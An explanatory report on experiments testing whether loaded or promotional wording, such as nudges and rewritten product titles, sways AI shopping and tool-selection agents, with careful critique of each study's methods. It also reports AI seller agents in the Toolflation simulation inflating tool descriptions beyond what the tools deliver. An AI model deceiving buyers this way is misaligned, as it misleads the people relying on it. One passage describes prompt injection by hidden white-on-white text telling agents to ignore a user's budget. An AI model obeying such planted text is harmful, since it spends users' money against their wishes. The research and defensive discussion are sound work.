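# How Clickbait and Emotionally Loaded Wording Sway AI Shopping and Decision Agents

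## How an AI agent chooses, and what counts as loaded wording

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that generates text in response to its input. An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task for a user, reading pages, clicking, or calling tools (outside programs such as a weather service or an email sender) until the task is done. Agents can compare products, pick software services and decide which sources to open, and much of what they read while doing so comes from people trying to sell something.

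Loaded wording is phrasing meant to attract or move a reader without adding a fact that anyone could check. An example is "The kettle that will change your mornings." The claim "Boils a liter in three minutes" doesn't count as loaded, even if it is false, because a buyer can time the kettle. Researchers have begun to test whether loaded wording changes what agents pick when the products stay the same.

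### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two electric kettles and put the better one in the cart. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test shop where researchers can inspect each stage of such a task. Their software, ABxLab, gives the agent the request in ordinary language and opens the two product pages in separate browser tabs. The agent receives no pictures, only a pruned version of the HTML (the code behind a web page) with the elements that would fit in the visible window. It has to scroll to read further down.

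The model then writes its reasoning and a short note to keep as memory, and chooses one of nine actions, such as clicking an element, filling in a field, scrolling or going back. The shop carries out the action and returns the new page. The earlier reasoning and notes remain visible to the model, so it can compare the second kettle with what it wrote about the first. The round ends when the agent adds a product to the cart, or after ten actions.

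The comparison therefore happens entirely in text, including the price, the star rating and the sales phrase. The HTML may label one piece of text as a title and another as a price, but no label distinguishes facts from slogans. ABxLab exploits this by sitting between the shop and the agent, where it can insert a sentence under a product's title before the agent reads the page, without changing the product.

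Other experiments use a shorter task. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, put four copies of one product on a page, identical except for their titles, and showed the page to models as text, as an image, or as both. Only multimodal models, which are also trained on images, can take the second and third forms. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, replaced shopping with tool selection. Agents received a request and two tool listings, each with a name and a description, and had to call exactly one tool.

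Researchers call this kind of test a forced choice because the model must pick exactly one of the options shown. This produces clean data, but it also means that even a weak preference can decide the result. A human shopper who sees no difference between two kettles can decline to choose, ask a question or shop elsewhere, but the agent must pick one. A large shift in its choices between equal kettles therefore does not show that it would buy a worse one.

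### Kinds of loaded wording

Clickbait is a headline that withholds or exaggerates information to get a click. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "They Said She Had Cancer. What Happens Next Will Blow Your Mind". Such headlines rely on the curiosity gap, the difference between what readers know and what they would like to know. They often create this gap by using "this" or "she" without saying what or whom the word refers to, so that readers click to find out. In the paper's comparison of 7,500 clickbait headlines with 7,500 from Wikinews, the clickbait headlines were longer (10 words on average against 7) but used shorter words, and about 22% of them contained contractions such as "you'll", against 0.6% of the news headlines. Typical subjects were courts, earthquakes and Obama in the news headlines, and "you", "everyone" and "dog" in the clickbait.

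Praise is sales language that makes no checkable claim. Wang sorts it into four kinds: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), social proof (the tool is popular with developers), authority (well-known software architects vouch for it) and outcome framing ("Leave your users delighted"). He deliberately kept checkable claims out of these phrases and ran a script to confirm that none contained a number, a unit or a word about what the tool can do.

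A nudge is a cue that steers a choice without removing options or changing the product. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on human decisions. The nudges in ABxLab go beyond praise to include expert recommendations, "best seller" claims, limited editions, warnings that a newer version exists, and free shipping. Some of these convey facts, which creates a problem discussed later in this report.

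Emotional arousal is how strongly a word or text excites someone, whether pleasantly or not. It is rated separately from pleasantness because a word can be both unpleasant and arousing, as people judged "anger" to be in a widely used list of word ratings that *Relations of social cognition with affective states* describes. Semantic size is how big people judge a word's meaning to be. The standard source is *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), a set of ratings from 829 native English speakers around the University of Glasgow. Each of its 5,553 words received about 33 ratings per scale, and the size scale runs from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.09. "Castle" is a bigger word and "pocket" a smaller one. Abstract words also have sizes, with "wealth" rated as big and "unique" as small.

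Yao and colleagues, who used the Glasgow ratings to score product titles, reasoned that words with bigger meanings tend to be more arousing, and that attention-grabbing headlines arouse people more than neutral ones. Titles full of such words might therefore attract a model the way clickbait attracts a person. The link between size and arousal is loose, however. Scott and colleagues found a correlation of .51, and their fitted curve accounts for only 27% of the variation. The ratings also describe how people respond to single words, and experiments are needed to test whether they apply to a model reading a whole title.

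### The same-facts test

The experiments share one standard. If two listings carry the same facts, rewording one of them should not change the choice.

Two invented kettles, A and B, both hold 1.7 liters, cost $35 and have 4.5 stars. When both have plain titles, an agent picks A in 100 of 200 runs, or 50%. When A's title is changed to "The Breathtaking Kettle Your Kitchen Has Been Waiting For" and nothing else changes, the agent picks A in 120 of another 200 runs, or 60%. The effect of the wording is 10 percentage points. Researchers mostly report points because the relative increase in A's sales, one fifth, makes the same effect sound larger.

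With 200 independent runs on each side, a 10-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the usual 95% range runs from just above 0 to nearly 20. With 2,000 runs on each side, the range would narrow to about 3 points either way. Rerunning an identical prompt helps little when the model is set to return its most likely answer each time. Wang, who used that setting, instead wrote 20 variants of the listings for each field of use.

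The 50% at the start is what chance predicts. An agent with no preference picks each of *n* options 1/*n* of the time, which is 50% for two kettles and 25% for four. A share of 35% is therefore below chance for a pair but above chance for a group of four. Chance is the right baseline only when the options are otherwise equal. If kettle A were cheaper, the agent might have picked it 85% of the time with its original title, and 85% would then be the baseline. ABxLab handles this by testing every pair of products three ways: with no added phrase, with the phrase on the first product, and with the phrase on the second.

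Order effects, which are changes in choice caused only by where or when an option appears, can badly distort the calculation, and in some models they are very large. When Wang gave two small OpenAI models a pair of identical listings, they chose the first-listed tool roughly 86% of the time and the second 14%, a gap of about 72 points. The effect can also favor the second option. In an earlier exploratory run with two neutral listings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first slot only 21% of the time. Order affects people much less, with Cherep and colleagues measuring an effect of 4 points in human shoppers.

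Imagine that the kettle agent leans heavily toward whatever comes first.

| Title of kettle A (invented figures) | A shown first | A shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Loaded | 90% | 30% | 60% |

A tester who always showed the loaded kettle first would see the agent choose it 90% of the time, compare that with the 50% expected by chance, and report an effect of 40 points. But 30 of those points come from the kettle's position. Running every trial in both orders and averaging the results recovers the true effect of 10 points. Even then, if an agent takes the first option 99 times in 100, the test can barely detect any effect of the wording.

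Listing order sways the agent most when the listings state the same facts, as they do in the same-facts test. In the smaller of Wang's two models, the order gap was 72 points for identical listings, 47 points for equivalent listings worded differently, and zero when one tool plainly did not cover what the user needed. An agent with no other basis for choosing falls back on position, and it may fall back on adjectives for the same reason.

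Keeping the facts equal also takes care. Sales copy is usually longer than plain copy, so Wang padded the descriptions with neutral filler to even out their length. The sales text in his exploratory study had been longer and contained words that hint at performance, such as "fastest", and he treats those results as evidence of direction only. Real product titles can already contain sales talk, so Cherep and colleagues filtered out titles with phrases like "top-rated" before adding their own.

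### When a sales phrase is evidence

Some persuasive wording is informative. If a shop has really cut the price from $45 to $35, "$10 off" is true and useful to the buyer, and an agent that ignored it would serve its user badly. The same is true of a genuine award from a testing laboratory. The same-facts test does not apply to either, because a listing that mentions the discount or award contains different facts from one that doesn't.

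By that standard, the ten ABxLab phrases are mixed. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a warning that the product cannot be returned both change the deal. An agent that can leave the page can check a claim that the review site Wirecutter made something its top pick. "Limited edition" has no bearing on how well a kettle works. A shift in choice after one of these phrases can be sensible or foolish depending on the phrase, and a single average over all ten does not separate the two.

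"Best seller" is the hardest case. A buyer who cannot test a kettle may reasonably rely on the judgment of those who bought one, but how far depends on how much more often the phrase appears on good products than on poor ones. Suppose it appears on 60% of good kettles and 20% of poor ones. A buyer who began with even odds that a kettle was good should, on seeing the phrase, raise the probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If any seller can use the phrase freely, it will appear equally often on good and poor kettles, and the probability should stay at 50%. The difference between the two cases is whether somebody checks the claim, and an agent looking at a single page often cannot tell.

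ABxLab attached the phrase "best seller" to each product of a pair in turn, which made it worthless as evidence, but the agent had no way of knowing that. A shift toward the labeled product therefore shows that the agent gives the phrase weight, but not by itself that doing so is unreasonable. Pure praise such as "world-class" is a better test of whether the weight is unreasonable, since it is much harder to say what such praise could be evidence of.

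*Toolflation* (2026), which simulates a marketplace for software tools, suggests that sellers' descriptions can quickly become unreliable. Buyers did well to trust the original descriptions, which human vendors had written for tools on Apify, a public store. The researchers then had AI agents act for the sellers, with no instruction except to compete. The agents rewrote the descriptions to win over AI buyers, and whichever model played the seller, the descriptions came to promise more than the tools could deliver. With one seller model, the claims became so inflated that buyers ended up choosing by position in the list.

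### Persuasion and planted instructions

Loaded wording is easy to confuse with prompt injection, an attack that works when a model treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction to follow. For example, a dishonest seller can hide a line on a product page, perhaps in white text on a white background, that tells any AI system reading it to ignore the user's budget and buy the item.

Planted instructions and loaded wording need different remedies. For planted instructions, a designer can aim for a firm rule that nothing on a web page has the authority to give the agent orders. No similar rule works for wording such as "world-class", because the agent has to read descriptions to do its job and decide how much weight to give each phrase. Cherep and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, saying that their nudges are meant to influence an agent, not to attack it. The distinction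 is sometimes unclear, since one of their scarcity phrases ends with "Buy now!", which is grammatically an order. But that phrase is in plain view, addresses any shopper, and was used on shop pages long before agents could read them.

### What headlines do to people

People also fail the same-facts test, as decades of research on framing have shown, so the models are being compared with a fallible standard. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2021) analyzed thousands of headline experiments by Upworthy, a site that was known for emotional appeals and drew 90 million people a month at its peak. Each experiment tested several headlines for the same article, and the wording substantially affected how many people clicked. Psychological theory was a poor guide to which wording would win. The data supported some of its predictions, failed to support many, and contradicted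 a few. (These results come from a January 2021 draft, where they are labeled preliminary and the final ones are described as likely to differ.) Earlier work that Banerjee and Urminsky review suggests one reason the predictions did poorly, which is that a curiosity gap draws people in only when they want the answer, and a vague headline can reduce a writer's credibility. Clickbait therefore doesn't work on everyone every time, and a mistaken click matters less than a mistaken purchase. For a fairer comparison with shopping agents, Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 people, who each made 50 choices from the same product pairs that the models saw.

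## Product titles rewritten to sound bigger

In a web shop, the product title serves as the headline. Yao, Yang and colleagues, who published their four-copies test in March 2025, examined whether models prefer titles with bigger words. They concluded that clickbait can sway models much as it sways people.

The test used the first 200 products in WebShop, a research collection of more than a million Amazon listings, including garden, fashion, beauty, electronics and grocery items. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, rewrote each title three times. One prompt asked it to polish the title, another to make it eye-catching, and the last to make it semantically big. Each model then received an instruction and a page showing four copies of the product, one with the original title and three with the rewrites, and picked one. The models did not have to search, scroll or keep notes, so the test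 was closer to a multiple-choice question than to real shopping.

Eighteen models were tested with the page as text. The ten multimodal models were also tested with a picture of the page alone, and with the text and picture together.

### From big words to attention

The idea that words for bigger things or ideas should attract more attention comes from research on human readers. *Semantic Size of Abstract Concepts* (Yao, Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2013) reports ratings for 220 English words, half concrete and half abstract. Each half had as many big words as small ones, with equal average length and nearly equal frequency. Among the abstract words, the big ones averaged 66 on a 100-point scale of emotional arousal and the small ones 41. Among the concrete words, the averages were closer, at 51 and 37. Across all the words, the correlation between size and arousal was .73.

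The psychologists also had 60 volunteers press a button to show whether a string of letters was a real word. The volunteers recognized the big words 16 milliseconds faster on average. The effect is reliable in the laboratory, but reading a word faster doesn't necessarily make anyone want the product.

Yao, Yang and colleagues infer that attention-grabbing headlines must be semantically bigger, because size is linked to arousal and such headlines have been found to be more arousing. This does not follow, because two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If size correlates with arousal at *r*, and arousal correlates with attention-grabbing at *s*, then size and attention-grabbing are guaranteed to be positively correlated only when *r*² + *s*² is greater than 1. With the psychologists' .73, *s* would have to exceed .68. With the .51 that Scott and colleagues found, it would have to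 exceed .86, which is a very high correlation for two psychological measures. The lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday vocabulary, because the psychologists picked words that were clearly big or clearly small, and leaving out the middle of a scale tends to strengthen a correlation.

The team scored the titles directly, so the shopping test does not depend entirely on this inference. On the Glasgow ratings, the average size was 3.83 for the original titles, 3.90 for the polished ones, 3.99 for the eye-catching ones and 4.05 for the semantically big ones. So GPT-4o did use words rated somewhat bigger when asked only for an eye-catching title.

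Big words aren't always pleasant, however. Bo Yao and colleagues give "crisis" as an example of a big abstract word, along with "trust" and "eternal". In their ratings, big abstract words varied much more in pleasantness than small ones, since many were either very pleasant or very unpleasant. GPT-4o is unlikely to have used words like "crisis" in product titles, so its big titles probably contain pleasant big words. A model that prefers those titles may be responding to the pleasantness.

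### What the models picked

These are the shares for GPT-4o and four other models, where chance would give each title 25%.

| Model | What it received | Big | Eye-catching | Polished | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 47.8% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | Text and picture | 30.5% | 29.6% | 27.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Picture | 25.25% | 26.25% | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 48.2% | 32.9% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
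| GPT-4o-mini | Text and picture | 50.0% | 29.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Picture | 30.7% | 26.3% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Text | 33.7% | 28.9% | 18.0% | 19.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Text | 23.6% | 26.85% | 27.8% | 21.75% |
| Qwen-7B | Text | 25.7% | 29.25% | 30.55% | 14.5% |

The last two rows show small models, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral and Qwen-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither favored the bigger-sounding titles. Qwen-7B did avoid the originals, while Mistral-7B chose almost at random.

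Each figure is an average over ten runs, and the team gives no margins of error. Ten runs over 200 products make 2,000 choices, so the standard error would be about 1 point if every choice were independent. But the runs repeat the same 200 sets of titles. In the worst case, a model gives the same answer in every run, which leaves only 200 independent choices and a standard error of about 3 points. Any share between 19% and 31% would then be compatible with chance.

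The text results hold up well under this analysis, and something in the rewritten titles clearly affected many of the models. Twelve of the 18 models chose the big title more than 31% of the time, and all 12 chose it more often than any of the other three titles. The other six chose it between 21.9% and 25.7% of the time. Averaged over all 18 models, the shares were 35% for the big titles, 27% for the eye-catching ones, 21% for the polished ones and 17% for the originals.

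GPT-4o's 30.5% with text and picture together does not pass the threshold. In that condition, it divided its choices almost evenly among the three rewrites and rarely chose the original. If its relative preference between two titles stayed the same without the other two, GPT-4o reading only text would choose the big title over the original 86% of the time and over the polished one 74% of the time. With the picture added, those figures would be 71% and 52%. The polished title is the better comparison for judging the effect of sounding bigger, because GPT-4o wrote both, and with the picture added the big title has almost no advantage over it.

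GPT-4o was close to chance on all four titles when given only the picture. Yao, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that multimodal models respond more to text than to images. A simpler explanation is that the models had trouble reading the titles in the picture and so were not swayed by them. The team does not report asking the models to copy out the titles, which would have shown whether they could read them.

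### How much bigger the titles were

The average ratings of the original and big titles differ by 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 7, about a fifth of the standard deviation for individual words in the Glasgow ratings (1.02). All four averages are below 4.09, the average for the whole word list, so even the "semantically big" titles use words rated slightly smaller than usual.

A noticeable change in wording can still raise a title's average rating only slightly. In a title with ten rated words, replacing one word rated 4.0 with another rated 6.2 raises the average by 0.22. If GPT-4o usually added a single grand word to the front of a title, a reader might well notice it. The small gap in average ratings makes size a less likely explanation for a 40-point difference between GPT-4o's shares for the big and original titles, but doesn't rule it out.

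The scores are also rough because Amazon titles are full of brand names, model numbers and measurements that the Glasgow list does not cover. A title's average therefore depends only on the words that are on the list, and it can rise when a rewrite drops a word rated small as well as when it adds one rated big. A language model could supply the missing ratings. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* compared ratings by GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4o, with the human ones and found positive correlations on every Glasgow scale, from .39 to .81. However, measuring the titles with a model closely related to the one that wrote them would introduce another problem.

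In eight of the 18 models, including GPT-4o, the order of preference exactly matches the order of the size scores, from big through eye-catching and polished to original. But adjectives and enthusiasm probably increase along with size, because the prompts called for progressively more than a tidy title. We therefore can't tell from this match whether the models were responding to size, adjectives or enthusiasm.

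### Other explanations for the preference

The original titles may simply have been bad. Sellers fill marketplace titles with search terms, and *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) describes many of these titles as lengthy, over-informative and sometimes incorrect. It cites a title of more than 30 words from Tmall, a Chinese marketplace, and a report that Amazon shoppers have a better experience with titles under 80 characters. A person might also have good reason to prefer a tidier title.

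Tidiness cannot explain the whole effect, however, because the polished titles did not do nearly as well as the ones rewritten to sound bigger. On average, the models chose a polished title only 4 points more often than an original, and four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, chose it less often. Most of the gain came with the two rewrites meant to attract attention. This supports the broader claim that promotional wording sways models, but it doesn't show which feature of the wording is responsible.

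The rewrites may also have changed the facts. An Amazon title often includes the pack size, the material or the devices a part fits. If a rewrite drops one of these details or adds a claim such as "durable", the four titles no longer pass the same-facts test, even though the rest of the page is identical. Yao, Yang and colleagues do not report comparing the titles' factual content or matching their length.

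GPT-4o wrote three of the four titles it judged. A bias toward its own style could explain why it so rarely picked the original, but not why it preferred its big titles to its polished ones. The preference for big titles also isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Yi-VL-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, picked the big title 50.4% of the time with text, and MiniCPM, a small multimodal model built on Meta's Llama 3, did so 52.45% of the time. Both figures are higher than GPT-4o's.

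Order effects could have distorted the results more. Yao, Yang and colleagues state that only the titles differed between the copies, but not whether the titles' order changed between trials. If the bigger-sounding title always came first, its position might explain part of its advantage. The weaker models' nearly even shares suggest that the team did vary the order. With a fixed order, a model that favored the first listing as heavily as Wang's two small models did would have produced very uneven shares, but Mistral-7B's four shares are all between 21.75% and 27.8%.

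Shuffling the titles would make those flat results hard to interpret for a different reason. A model that always takes the first copy would then pick each title 25% of the time. Mistral-7B may therefore have been resistant to the wording, or it may have chosen by position and hardly compared the titles. Only a breakdown by position could show which.

Another explanation the team gives for the Mistral and Qwen results is that these models understand semantic size poorly. They base this partly on a test in which models paired an abstract word with one of three concrete words, one big, one medium and one small. Mistral-7B doesn't fit this explanation well. It matched big abstract words with big concrete words 45% of the time and small with small 40% of the time, close to the human rates of 49% and 41%. Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 33% and 35%, about chance, yet it chose the big product title 36.3%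 of the time, compared with 23.6% for Mistral-7B.

The team's explanation fits better across the whole group. Over the 18 models, the average of a model's two matching scores has a correlation of about .56 with the share of big titles it chose. This supports the explanation, although the models come from a few families and are not 18 independent cases. Another possibility is that stronger models do better at both tasks because they read more carefully, since a model has to notice the difference between two titles before it can prefer one.

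### What "emotionally engaged" could mean

Yao, Yang and colleagues describe multimodal models as "more emotionally engaged in decision-making" than text-only models, a comparison the next section examines. The phrase could mean several things, and the experiment does not support any of them very well.

The most modest reading is that the models are more likely to choose titles with wording that people find arousing. The team could have tested this but scored the titles only for size. The Glasgow list also has an arousal rating for every word, so the same calculation would have given each title an arousal score. Without those scores, the link between the models' choices and human arousal rests on the correlation between size and arousal in single words.

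A bolder interpretation is that something inside the model works the way arousal works in people. Bo Yao and colleagues define arousal as a state of physiological and psychological alertness. A language model has no body, so its counterpart would have to be an internal signal that rises with exciting text and pushes the model toward a choice. Researchers could look for activity in the model that tracks how arousing a text is, check that it increases with the big titles, and then suppress it to see whether the preference for those titles goes away. The team examined the internal activity of several models, but only for signs of whether a single word was big or small, and not while the models were shopping. Counts of which titles a model picked are not evidence either way about whether it feels anything.

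The results with pictures also fit the emotional explanation poorly. The team argues that models are most engaged when they have both text and image, and that almost all the multimodal models then chose the bigger titles. With both, the bigger title was the most common choice for eight of the ten models. But on average, the same ten models chose it less often with the picture (33%) than with text alone (37%). Adding the picture raised the share in five models and lowered it in the other five, including MiniCPM, where it fell from 52.45% to 28.35%.

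A simpler explanation doesn't involve emotion. If sellers wrote more carefully and grandly about better products in the text a model learned from, the model could treat a grand title as a weak sign of quality. When it must choose among four identical products, a weak sign is enough to decide the choice. Yao, Yang and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest that models "may rely on semantic size as a cue for importance or relevance". The model would then be misjudging evidence, like a buyer who trusts a "best seller" label that any seller can use.

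The right fix depends on why the titles sway the model. A designer who thinks the model is reacting to emotional language might instruct it to ignore that language, but if the model is misreading titles as evidence, it needs better evidence, such as verified reviews or a specification sheet. The experiment does not show how well either fix would work. It also does not show that the bias leaves buyers worse off, because all four copies were the same product.

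### How to test size on its own

The title experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated it. The closest test on a newer model is in Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which measured how 19 influence techniques in comparison articles shift the product rankings of seven models. Framing affected all seven, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So persuasive wording in general can still sway newer models, but because the test used whole articles, it doesn't show whether bigger-sounding words in a title matter.

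The easiest improvement to the original experiment would be to have GPT-4o write a fifth version of each title using semantically *small* words, with the same length and enthusiasm as the big version. If models favored the small version as much as the big one, the promotional style would be the likely cause, and size would not be needed to explain the result. If they favored it no more than the polished version, the evidence for an effect of size would be much stronger.

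A stricter test would change a single word in the title instead of having GPT-4o rewrite it. The word could be the name of a product line, since "giant" or "mini" would make a claim about the kettle itself. For example, the two titles might be "Eternal Electric Kettle, 1.7 L" and "Impulse Electric Kettle, 1.7 L". Bo Yao and colleagues class "eternal" as big and "impulse" as small, and both words have seven letters. Any one pair will have some flaw ("eternal" may suggest a kettle that lasts), so the test needs many pairs, matched for pleasantness and frequency as well as length. *LexOPS*, a free program for building such matched word lists, includes the Glasgow ratings for size and arousal.

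With both ratings, the researchers could also test size and arousal separately. The two tend to rise together, but the correlation is far from perfect, so the list should still contain some big, calm words and some small, exciting ones. The researchers could then draw names from four groups (big and exciting, big and calm, small and exciting, small and calm) and attach names from each group to the same products. If agents chose the big, calm names more often than the small, calm ones, size would have an effect of its own. If they favored only the exciting names, arousal would be the better explanation, and the original reasoning would be half right.

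Researchers should show each pair in both orders and test models from several companies. The University of Illinois guide *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* recommends changing one thing per run, repeating each condition several times and reporting each model's difference from the baseline. Researchers would need about 800 independent choices per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%.

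Finally, the experimenters should vary the price too, for example by raising the price of the kettle with the bigger-sounding title by 1%, then 2%, then 5%, and recording when the model switches to the cheaper one. A model that switches at 1% is using the title only to choose between otherwise equal products, but if it still buys the kettle with the bigger-sounding title at 5%, its user pays 5% more for the same product because of the wording.

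## Whether training on images makes models easier to sway

Yao and colleagues draw on three experiments, including their test of product titles, to argue that training on images gives a model a more human-like sense of semantic size, much as people learn what is big by seeing and handling things. They also argue that the better a model's sense of size, the more strongly it is drawn to titles full of big words. If both claims hold, adding vision to a shopping agent also makes it easier to manipulate with words.

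This argument is about the effect of training on images, which is separate from the effect of showing a model a picture of the page while it chooses. That picture might strengthen or weaken the effect of the wording, however the model was trained. A picture can also be persuasive on its own, as when a seller photographs a kettle in a sunlit kitchen. Each of these possibilities needs its own test.

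### The metaphor test

The first experiment adapts one from psychology. *What can size tell us about abstract conceptual processing?* (Bo Yao, Taylor and Sereno, 2022) found that people link the size of an abstract idea to the physical size of objects. Its participants completed sentences such as "To roar is like a(n)..." by choosing one of three objects. The shopping team expanded the original 110 questions to 512, covering 128 abstract words, and gave them to 74 people and 21 models.

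Half of the questions offer a big, a medium and a small object. For "roar", the options might be "ship", "sofa" and "seed" (an invented example), and someone who thinks of a roar as big would tend to pick the ship. The other half offer three objects of similar size, to check that choices even out when size gives no reason to prefer one. The team matched the words for length and roughly for frequency, and left out objects too close in meaning to the abstract word, since many people would answer "lion" for "roar" without thinking about size.

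Guessing would match big with big, or small with small, 33% of the time. People scored 49% and 41%, so the link is real but fairly loose. Vicuna-7B, a text-only model derived from Meta's Llama, scored 33% and 31%, no better than guessing. A version of Vicuna-7B from LLaVA, a project that adds image input to existing language models, scored 37.5% and 38%.

The same thing happened in most of the other pairs. Besides the LLaVA version of Vicuna-7B, the team tested seven multimodal models along with their text-only bases. The average of each model's two matching rates rose in seven of the eight pairs, by about 4 points on average, and fell only for Mistral. If image training made no difference, seven or more rises out of eight would happen by chance about one time in 28. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because two of the multimodal models share a base, Llama-3-8B, but the results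 still give the first step of the argument some support.

A model can have a sense of size and still score low. Adding an instruction to consider the semantic size of the abstract word raised GPT-4o's matching rates from 50% and 43% to 70% and 66%, so it had the knowledge but was not using much of it. Vicuna-7B stayed at chance even with the instruction, so it may lack that knowledge.

The averages can also overstate how closely a model's choices follow the words. Qwen-VL-Chat, the multimodal version of Qwen-7B, picked the big object 48% of the time for big words and 45% of the time for small ones, so its preference for big objects barely depended on the word. Its average was still above chance because it tended to avoid the medium objects, which never count as a match.

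### Looking for size inside the models

The second experiment examines the models' internal activity instead of their answers. A language model contains many attention heads, small units that each gather information from other parts of the text and output a list of numbers, called activations. The team gave each model one word at a time, recorded the activations, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from them whether the word was big or small.

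A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(big) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit words with known sizes. If the probe then classifies new words correctly, the activations must contain information about size in a fairly simple form. The team trained a separate probe for every head in every layer on 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%.

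Accuracy rose with image training in six of the seven pairs that the team probed, but for abstract words, four of the six rises were smaller than one point. Vicuna-7B, for example, went from 57.92% to 58.14%. The test set holds only about 38 of the 128 abstract words, so a single word is worth 2.6 points. Averaging over many probes and ten runs smooths the figures, but it cannot make up for so few test words if every run uses the same ones. Yao and colleagues do not say whether they drew a new test set for each run.

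They also report the ROC-AUC score, which gives a different result. This score is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen big word a higher probability than a randomly chosen small one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. The score fell in four of the seven pairs for abstract words and in three for concrete words. The average change was slightly negative for both.

Accuracy and ROC-AUC can disagree because accuracy depends on where the probe draws the line between big and small. Suppose a probe gives two big words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two small words 0.7 and 0.6. Both big words rank above both small ones, so the ROC-AUC is 100%, but a cutoff at 0.5 labels all four words big, so accuracy is only 50%. Something like this may have happened with Llama-3-8B, whose probes had an accuracy of 50.75% for abstract words and a ROC-AUC of 72%. In CogVLM2, a multimodal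 model built on it, accuracy rose to 58% while the ROC-AUC slipped to 69%. This is probably because the cutoff fell in a better place, not because big and small words were easier to separate.

The choice of measure matters most for Mistral. Its accuracy on abstract words was below 50% both before and after image training. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that it has trouble grasping size, which they also use to explain why big product titles didn't sway it. But by ROC-AUC, the multimodal Mistral had the best probes for abstract words of all 14 models, at 73.7%. By that measure, its activations separated big from small more clearly than any other model's, yet it chose the big title only 23.25% of the time.

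Even if a probe performed well, it might not be detecting size. The team matched the words for length and frequency but not for emotion, and Yao, Vasiljevic and colleagues had already shown that size and emotional arousal tend to go together, so the probe could be picking up arousal instead. Even if it did detect size, the model might not use that information when choosing a product.

### The same models in the shop

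The team's shopping results offer a check on the second step of the argument, that a better sense of size makes big titles more attractive. Yao and colleagues say multimodal models prefer big titles more strongly. In the text-only condition, where every model read the same pages, the ten multimodal models did choose the big title more often on average, 37% of the time compared with 32% for the eight text-only models.

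These two averages mix models from different companies, so a better comparison is between each multimodal model and the text-only model it was built from. The table shows these pairs, along with the average scores from the metaphor test.

| Text-only base | Multimodal version | Metaphor score, before and after | Share choosing the big title, before and after | Change in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
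| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA | 32.2%, 37.9% | 24.90%, 34.75% | +9.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaVA | 35.6%, 40.4% | 38.25%, 32.50% | −5.75 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA | 42.5%, 39.1% | 23.60%, 23.25% | −0.35 |
| Yi-6B | Yi-VL-6B | 38.7%, 41.7% | 44.95%, 36.80% | −8.15 |
| Yi-34B | Yi-VL-34B | 42.6%, 43.0% | 31.55%, 50.40% | +18.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | CogVLM2 | 34.1%, 37.7% | 36.30%, 21.90% | −14.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | MiniCPM | 34.1%, 47.3% | 36.30%, 52.45% | +16.15 |
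| Qwen-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | 34.4%, 37.3% | 25.70%, 23.45% | −2.25 |

The share rose in three pairs and fell in five. The average change was +1.7 points and the median was −1.3. If we treat the eight pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 12, so these results don't show whether image training makes models a little easier to sway, a little harder, or neither.

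If each model gave the same answers in all ten runs, a change would need to exceed about 9 points to stand out from the noise. Four changes do, and three of them are rises, which are the best evidence that training on images makes models easier to sway. The fourth is a 14-point fall in CogVLM2, which started from the same base as MiniCPM and ended up 30 points below it. Other differences between those two models matter far more here than the image training they share.

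The metaphor scores do not explain the pattern either. Yi-34B had the largest rise in the shop but almost no gain on the metaphor test, while CogVLM2 improved on the metaphor test but had the largest fall in the shop. Over the eight pairs, the two changes correlate at .29, or −.20 without MiniCPM. Across all 18 models, those with better metaphor scores do tend to choose more big titles. But if acquiring a sense of size caused the preference, the models that gained most from image training should have shifted most toward the big titles, and apart from MiniCPM there is little sign that they did.

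Research on people gives one reason to expect a weak link. The preprint of *What can size tell us about abstract conceptual processing?* reports that the psychologists' volunteers were also affected by whether a word's type size matched the size of its meaning. This effect was large when they judged words by size and significantly smaller when they judged them by emotionality. So even in people, the influence of size depends on the task, and someone choosing a kettle is not judging the words in its title by size.

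Yao and colleagues suggest that some of the exceptions arise because insufficient multimodal training can damage a model's sense of size, and they give Qwen-VL-Chat as an example. This may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test. If image training counts as good only when it produces human-like results, no pair of models could count against the claim. Testing it would require a separate measure of training quality, such as accuracy at describing pictures, chosen before anyone looked at the shopping results.

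The multimodal GPT-4o chose the big title 14 points more often than the text-only GPT-3.5-turbo, but training on images may not explain the gap. GPT-4o is not GPT-3.5-turbo with image training added. The two are different generations of product, and OpenAI has not published enough about either to show how much of the gap comes from images rather than from size, training text or later tuning.

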